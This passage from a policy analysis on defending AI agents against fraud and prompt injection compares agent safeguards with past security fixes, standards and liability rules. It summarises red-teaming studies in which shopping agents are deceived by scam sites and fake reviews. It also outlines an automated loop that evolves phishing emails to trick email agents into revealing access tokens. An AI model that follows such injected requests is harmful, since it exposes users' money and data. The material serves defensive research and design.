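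Overall, losses rose 19% to £576.4 million, and banks returned £354.3 million to victims, as Seers reported for Reuters. Investment scams accounted for £221.5 million of the losses, up 40%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

### The British reimbursement rule

In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks and payment firms to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule excludes some payments, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and firms can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. Seers describes Britain as the only country with such a requirement.

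The rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent the fraud and is not meant to improve the customer's judgment. Banks have information that the victim lacks. For example, the receiving bank may notice that a new account is collecting large sums from strangers and passing them on within minutes.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). It found that the monthly value of scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

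Frontier's 21% fall and UK Finance's 19% rise can both be right, because the two organisations date scams differently. UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier by when the scam happened. Victims of investment scams can take a long time to realise they were scammed, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 probably concerned payments from before the rule. For the same reason, Frontier could not assess the rule's effect on long-running scams.

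It is also unclear how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which Frontier takes as a sign that the new incentives worked. But firms with unusually high losses in one year tend to have lower losses later even if nothing changes. Some criminals may also have moved to payments outside the rule. The PSR's announcement attributes nearly 35,000 fewer scams to the policy, but Frontier's own conclusion, that the rule was at least partly responsible, is easier to defend.

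Frontier found no evidence that customers had changed their behaviour, and only 24% knew about the rule. If the rule reduced fraud, it did so without making customers harder to deceive. UK Finance, whose members pay the reimbursements, argues that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and wants technology companies to share the cost because 66% of cases begin online.

### Caps, delays and reversals

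A designer who cannot prevent an agent from making bad decisions can still limit the losses, most simply by capping what the agent spends. The harness has to limit the total as well as each payment, because an agent capped only at $150 per purchase could lose $1,500 in ten purchases. A cap can be high enough to cover most cases. The British limit of £85,000 covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims, although it caps reimbursement and not the payment itself.

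A delay is useful only if someone is likely to learn something during it. If the harness holds an order for a day and sends the user a summary, the user may notice that the agent has bought the wrong size. The same delay would rarely expose an investment scam, which can look like a success for months.

Delays are more effective if they bring in another person. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, bank staff learn to recognise possible fraud victims and to call the police. This still relies on human judgment, but the fraudster has not spent weeks persuading the bank's staff. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff raised the alarm, and the police arrested two men waiting in a van outside. The scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025.

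Reversal works well for purchases the shop will take back, but it does not work for a secret someone has already read. Bank transfers can also be hard to reverse, because a criminal may have moved the money through several accounts before the victim notices. Someone also has to decide who deserves a refund. Frontier's report mentions first-party fraud, in which customers falsely claim to be victims to get money back. A company that promises to reverse an agent's mistakes has to judge such claims, so it has postponed the difficult decision to a time when there may be more evidence.

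### Narrower tasks and independent sources

Narrowing the task can remove the need for judgment. If the user chooses the exact model of headphones and lists three acceptable shops, the agent only has to find the lowest total price. The harness can check the product code, the shop and the amount, so fake reviews have no effect. But the user has to do the research. If the user instead asks the agent for a shortlist, the reviews still influence which headphones appear on it.

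Independent sources keep more of the agent's usefulness. Suppose a product has 200 honest reviews averaging 3.4 stars, and the seller wants to raise the average to 4.0 by adding m fake five-star reviews. The seller needs

(200 × 3.4 + 5m) ÷ (200 + m) = 4.0

which gives m = 120. If anyone can post a review, a language model can write 120 of them almost for free. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the seller also has to arrange 120 orders. If the agent must find a favourable test in a consumer magazine as well, the seller has to deceive or bribe the magazine. Each requirement makes the attack more expensive without making it impossible.

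Software can check that two sources have different web addresses, but not that different people wrote them, and one seller may run several review sites. The harness would also have to require the model to compare sources instead of leaving that choice to the model. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of their models to consult other websites, neither did so in any of 100 runs.

### Better judgment

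Training and instructions may help agents more than they have helped people. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying. The share of successful scams fell by 24 percentage points in the three models they tested. The warning also reduced the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health reduced clicks by only 1.7 points, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. An agent also doesn't have to remember the warning as an employee would, because the harness can add it to every request.

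A harness could go further and ask a model directly, before each payment, whether the site is fraudulent, since models did so well at that question. The main problem would then be false alarms about legitimate shops. Suppose that one in every 100 shops an agent visits is a scam, and that the model recognises 97% of scams but wrongly accuses 4% of honest shops, roughly the average in Wu and colleagues' test. Out of 10,000 shops, it would flag 97 of the 100 scams and 396 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about four in five warnings would be false. That might be acceptable if the agent went to another shop, but users who had to review each warning might soon start to ignore them.

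### Whether models differ from people here

The limit argument applies equally to people and models, but developers can measure a model's judgment much more thoroughly. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials with no memory carried over between them, which would be impossible with a human shopper. When such a test exposes a weakness, the developer can correct it in every copy of the model.

Test results can mislead, however, if the attacks are out of date. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, and all six handled every message safely. The researchers then used an automated process to write better ones:

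1. A model proposes a change to a set of instructions for writing phishing emails.
2. A second model writes emails from those instructions, and the first model checks that they are realistic. Explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions are not allowed.
3. The agent under attack handles a fresh batch of emails.
4. The process keeps the change only if the agent performs worse than before.

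Four of the six agents became much easier to deceive. The most successful emails tended to present the request as part of work already under way. In one, a supposed colleague discussed a data migration and asked for an access token that was still missing from the settings. Emails that relied on authority and urgency, which phishing training often warns about, did badly. In a small test, two agents caught all of them.

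Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, and some attacks carry over to other models. Tan and colleagues combined what they had learned into a single set of instructions and tried it on nine other agents without adapting it. Four detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The batches were small. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so no real data was at risk.

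The other five agents mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email in the tests that used attacks tuned to each of the six original agents. The model mattered more than the attack, so a company could gain some protection by having another developer's model review important decisions, as long as the two models don't miss the same attacks.

An average success rate can hide how often copies of a model fail together. If scams deceive a model in 11% of runs, each site might deceive about one copy in nine, or one site in nine might deceive nearly every copy. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their results don't show which is true. The difference matters greatly if an attacker can test a site privately before launching it. If 100,000 people used the same agent with a spending limit of $150, a site that deceived one copy in nine could take about $1.7 million, and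 a site that deceived all of them could take $15 million. In both cases, no user would lose more than $150. To limit the total, a payment company would have to notice that thousands of agents had suddenly started buying from a new shop, and hold the money until someone had investigated.

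## Who had to act, how long it took and what broke

A payment company that holds back money from a suspicious shop can protect thousands of users at once. Many older fixes also depended on a company with similar reach, and on how much inconvenience its customers would accept. The table compares eight fixes from earlier sections and adds the chip card. Where the first date is uncertain, it gives the latest year by which people knew of the attack.

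| Fix | Attack known | Protection became the default | Who could impose it | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | 1995, with JavaScript itself | 1995 | Netscape, then other browser makers | Little, because web scripts were new |
| Non-executable memory | By 1988 | 2003 in OpenBSD, 2004 for core Windows programs | Makers of operating systems and processors | Older programs that generated code as they ran |
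| AutoRun limits | By 2009 | 2011 on Windows XP and Vista | Microsoft | Programs that started from a USB stick |
| Macro block | By 1999 | July 2022 to January 2023 | Microsoft | Macros in many shared files, templates and add-ins |
| Strict HTTPS (HSTS) | By 2012 | From 2012, at sites that request it | Browser makers and each site | Sites with faulty certificates |
| Parameterised queries | 1990s | Gradually, after about 2010 | No single company | Code that pasted text into queries |
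| Passkeys | 1990s | Not yet, at most sites | Each site | Account recovery for people who lose a device |
| Chip cards in the US | By 2002 | No mandate, but a change in liability in October 2015 | Card networks | Shops without chip terminals became liable for some fraud |
| Payment name checks in Britain | By 2020 | A warning, which customers can usually ignore | Banks and their regulator | Some payments to mistyped names |

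Fixes generally spread fastest where a few vendors controlled the platform and could switch the protection on for everyone. Microsoft limited AutoRun with an update that required no action from users. Passkeys have powerful supporters, including the makers of the main browsers, but each website has to turn off password logins itself.

SQL injection is an exception, since it became rare on websites even though nobody controlled them all, but that took a decade of breaches after the peak. Macros are a different kind of exception, because Microsoft controlled Office completely and was still slow to act. The Stack traces macro abuse to the 1990s and mentions the Melissa virus of 1999, so Microsoft took more than 20 years to block macros by default. The change then reached even the slowest business release of Office within a year of its announcement. Control of a platform therefore seems to explain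 how quickly a fix spreads after the vendor decides to act, but not how soon the vendor decides. The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from nine cases, most of them successes.

### How Microsoft reversed the macro block

Microsoft announced the macro block in February 2022. Many users objected in the comments under the announcement because they relied on macros and found the workarounds awkward. Microsoft began rolling out the block to a preview version of Office on 12 April.

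In early July, a user named Vince Hardwick tried to reproduce the new warning for a presentation about his company's macros, but it did not appear. He asked Microsoft why. Angela Robertson, a Microsoft employee, replied in a comment on 6 July, "Based on feedback received, a rollback has started" (The Hacker News, 2022). She apologised that it had begun before Microsoft told customers.

Hardwick's company had already paid for a digital certificate to sign its macros, according to ITPro's *'This is a terrible idea'*. Security specialists were also dismayed. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she had lost count of the campaigns that used macros against civil society groups. Selena Larson of Proofpoint pointed out that attackers had already begun changing their methods because of the macro block.

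Within a week, Microsoft called the reversal temporary. ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) quotes Microsoft's explanation that it wanted to make the change easier to use. Hurley's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* reports that Microsoft announced the block's return on 20 July. The main release of Office began to receive it a week later.

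The most visible improvement was in Microsoft's instructions. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* found about a thousand new words in them, mostly in a table of ways to unblock files. Companies had some need for the table. Microsoft says, for example, that Office may block macros in a file on a company's own network if an employee opens it through an IP address. Microsoft recommends signing the macros, but this does not work for Excel add-ins that carry the internet mark. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project only in August 2024.

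Complaints are a poor measure of whether such a change is worthwhile, because someone whose monthly report stops working knows what happened and whom to blame, but someone the block saves from malware may never find out. The episode also shows a drawback of relying on one vendor, because Microsoft could withdraw the protection as easily as it introduced it.

### Chip cards and the liability shift

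A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces new data for each transaction, so copied data is useless at a chip terminal. Britain began moving to chips in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. American card networks didn't announce their plans until 2011 and 2012.

The card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud rather than requiring anyone to adopt chips. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss from fraud in shops. After that date, the shop bore the loss from a counterfeit if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no working chip terminal. If both or neither had adopted chips, the bank still paid.

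The change gave shops a reason to act. Their fraud losses on in-person payments with a signature rose sixfold as a share of sales. Most of the increase came from losses shifting from banks to shops, because total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not increased. In the first year, shops lost on average just over $900 per $1 million of stripe payments, which may not have been enough to make a small shop hurry. They lost about $2 per $1 million of chip payments, but this is weak evidence of how well chips work, since banks were liable for most of that fraud.

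The move to chip cards was slower and messier than an Office update. American rules require that shops be able to choose a network for debit payments, and card networks argued for years over how chip cards would allow this. Some smaller shops bought terminals in time but remained liable while they waited for certification. Visa later limited what banks could charge back to shops, for instance by excluding counterfeit fraud under $25. Fuel stations had until 2017, later extended to 2020, because replacing the equipment in their pumps was slow and expensive, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. Fraud losses at fuel stations rose meanwhile, and Hayashi and colleagues suspect that criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes while they still could.

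Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, measured what happened across the country in the first full year. The counterfeit figures come from the Federal Reserve (2018) announcement of their report:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
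| All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, such as online purchases | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card spending | $13.55 | $13.46 |

In-person fraud fell by 21%, but remote fraud rose by 34%, and the overall rate hardly changed. A chip does not protect a card number that someone types into a website. The totals can't prove that the same criminals moved online, but remote fraud also rose in many other countries after they adopted chips.

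Counterfeiting continued to fall. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) gives a much larger reduction than the first-year figures. According to a Visa infographic, the figure compares the third quarter of 2018 with the same quarter of 2015 and covers only shops that fully accepted chips. The fall across all shops was probably smaller, because a copied stripe still worked at shops that didn't fully accept chips.

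### Who could impose a default on agents

No company controls language agents as Microsoft controls Office. Five groups each control part of the path from untrusted text to a consequential action:

| Group | What it has shipped or standardised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Chrome limits an agent to sites relevant to the task and asks before payments | A model judges which sites are relevant |
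| Model providers | OpenAI and Anthropic train models to resist injection, and OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode | Training gives no guarantee, and Lockdown Mode is optional |
| Makers of coding tools | Claude Code screens commands by default on most plans, and Visual Studio Code restricts unfamiliar folders | A model can misjudge a command, and a user can trust a malicious folder |
| Maintainers of tool protocols | The Model Context Protocol's authorisation scheme ties each token to one service | A deceived agent can still misuse a valid token |
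| Site operators | Researchers have written page labels for test sites, as in SPIDES | Each operator would have to label its own pages |

Browser makers are in the position most like the one that let earlier fixes spread. There are few of them, they update their software automatically, and their browsers already track the origin of every page. Site operators are in the weakest position because labels, like passkeys, require work from each site, and an agent gains little until many sites have done it.

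A browser maker cannot protect an agent that runs outside the browser, such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's harness is open source, so anyone can remove its checks. Model providers reach more of these agents, but a provider that only supplies the model does not control which tool calls the harness carries out. A company that makes both the model and the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, could impose a deterministic check without waiting for anyone else.

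### Standards

The European standards organisation ETSI made one of the first attempts to set minimum security requirements for AI in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as TS 104 223. The document's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and it lists indirect prompt injection among the risks. ETSI (2026) announced in January that a revised version had become a full European Standard, EN 304 223. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), national standards bodies from more than 30 countries took part in the consultation, and the standard could help companies meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act.

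Under the new version, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and must assess the risks. This would rule out an assistant that can delete files when it only needs to read a calendar. But an email assistant needs to read strangers' messages, search the inbox and send replies, so it could meet this requirement and still have all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. ETSI also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell users, though users may have no way to reduce the risk.

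David C, whose advice for Britain's NCSC follows the earlier ETSI specification, is more specific about design. He tells developers to focus on deterministic safeguards and to be wary of products that promise to "stop" prompt injection.

American work was at an earlier stage in late 2026. In January, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for advice on securing agents (CADE, *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*), and in February it started an agent standards initiative. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for managing agents' identities. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the standards initiative may eventually influence what buyers demand from suppliers and what regulators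 expect, which would give it force without a new law.

The US government has also published advice on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents and notifying the government. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) But it defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. An incident in which an agent obeyed an injected instruction would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although many of the practices would still be useful.

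### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The liability shift for chip cards worked without a dispute over who had been careless. Who paid depended on whether the card had a chip and whether the shop had a working terminal. A similar rule for agents would need to depend on facts that are equally easy to check.

Signed payment mandates could help determine who bears a loss. Suppose a user signs a mandate for $80 and the agent pays $800. A rule could charge the loss to the payment company if it received the mandate and ignored the mismatch, or to the agent's provider if the agent paid without a mandate. Both companies would then have a reason to support mandates, much as shops had a reason to buy terminals. A similar rule for email agents could make the provider pay if its harness sent private data to an address the user had not approved.

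Such a rule would not settle who should pay for bad headphones with fake reviews, because the agent bought what the user asked for and every check passed. Britain's reimbursement rule for bank transfers avoids a question like this by splitting the cost equally between the two payment firms. A similar rule for agents would encourage providers to look for fraud, but they might also block purchases from small or new shops.

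Such losses may not appear in fraud statistics. Gerdes and colleagues count only payments made without the cardholder's permission, and exclude a cardholder's payment for goods that never arrive. If a user has authorised an agent to shop, the agent's payment to a fake shop would probably count as the user's own. A regulator who relied on those figures could conclude that agents were causing little fraud.

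### The case against restricting agents

Companies that sell agents have a serious objection to all this. Customers want agents that can handle tasks nobody planned for, and a strict harness blocks many of those tasks. OpenClaw's popularity supports this objection. By May 2026, about six months after its release, it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, although researchers had recorded more than 100 vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues observe that an agent's usefulness depends closely on how many features it supports. Agents designed mainly for security usually have fewer features, and the most popular kind of agent often adds protections in ways that preserve convenience.

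GitHub stars measure interest in free software, not what a bank or hospital would buy. Still, a vendor that restricts its agent when competitors don't risks losing customers to them. The card networks reduced this problem by giving most shops the same deadline. Agent vendors have no common rulebook, so they might need a standard that large buyers insist on or a liability rule that covers all providers.

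Restrictions also don't have to apply to every task. Microsoft kept macros available to companies that signed them or stored them in trusted folders. An agent could likewise work freely on a copy of a project or with text from trusted sources, and face limits only when untrusted text might influence a payment or a message. With a strong model, PRUDENTIA failed only a few more tasks when it worked under such rules and could not ask for approval. A vendor might accept that loss for an office assistant, but the loss would be greater for tasks that depend heavily on text from strangers.

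The timing of a restriction also affects how much it breaks. The same-origin policy disrupted little because it arrived with the scripts it restricted, while the macro block had to accommodate decades of spreadsheets. David C warns that companies are repeating the history of SQL injection by building language models into most applications before they have dealt with the risk. A later restriction might break any process that a company has built around an unrestricted agent. Waiting has one advantage, though, because stronger models have been better at completing tasks within strict rules.
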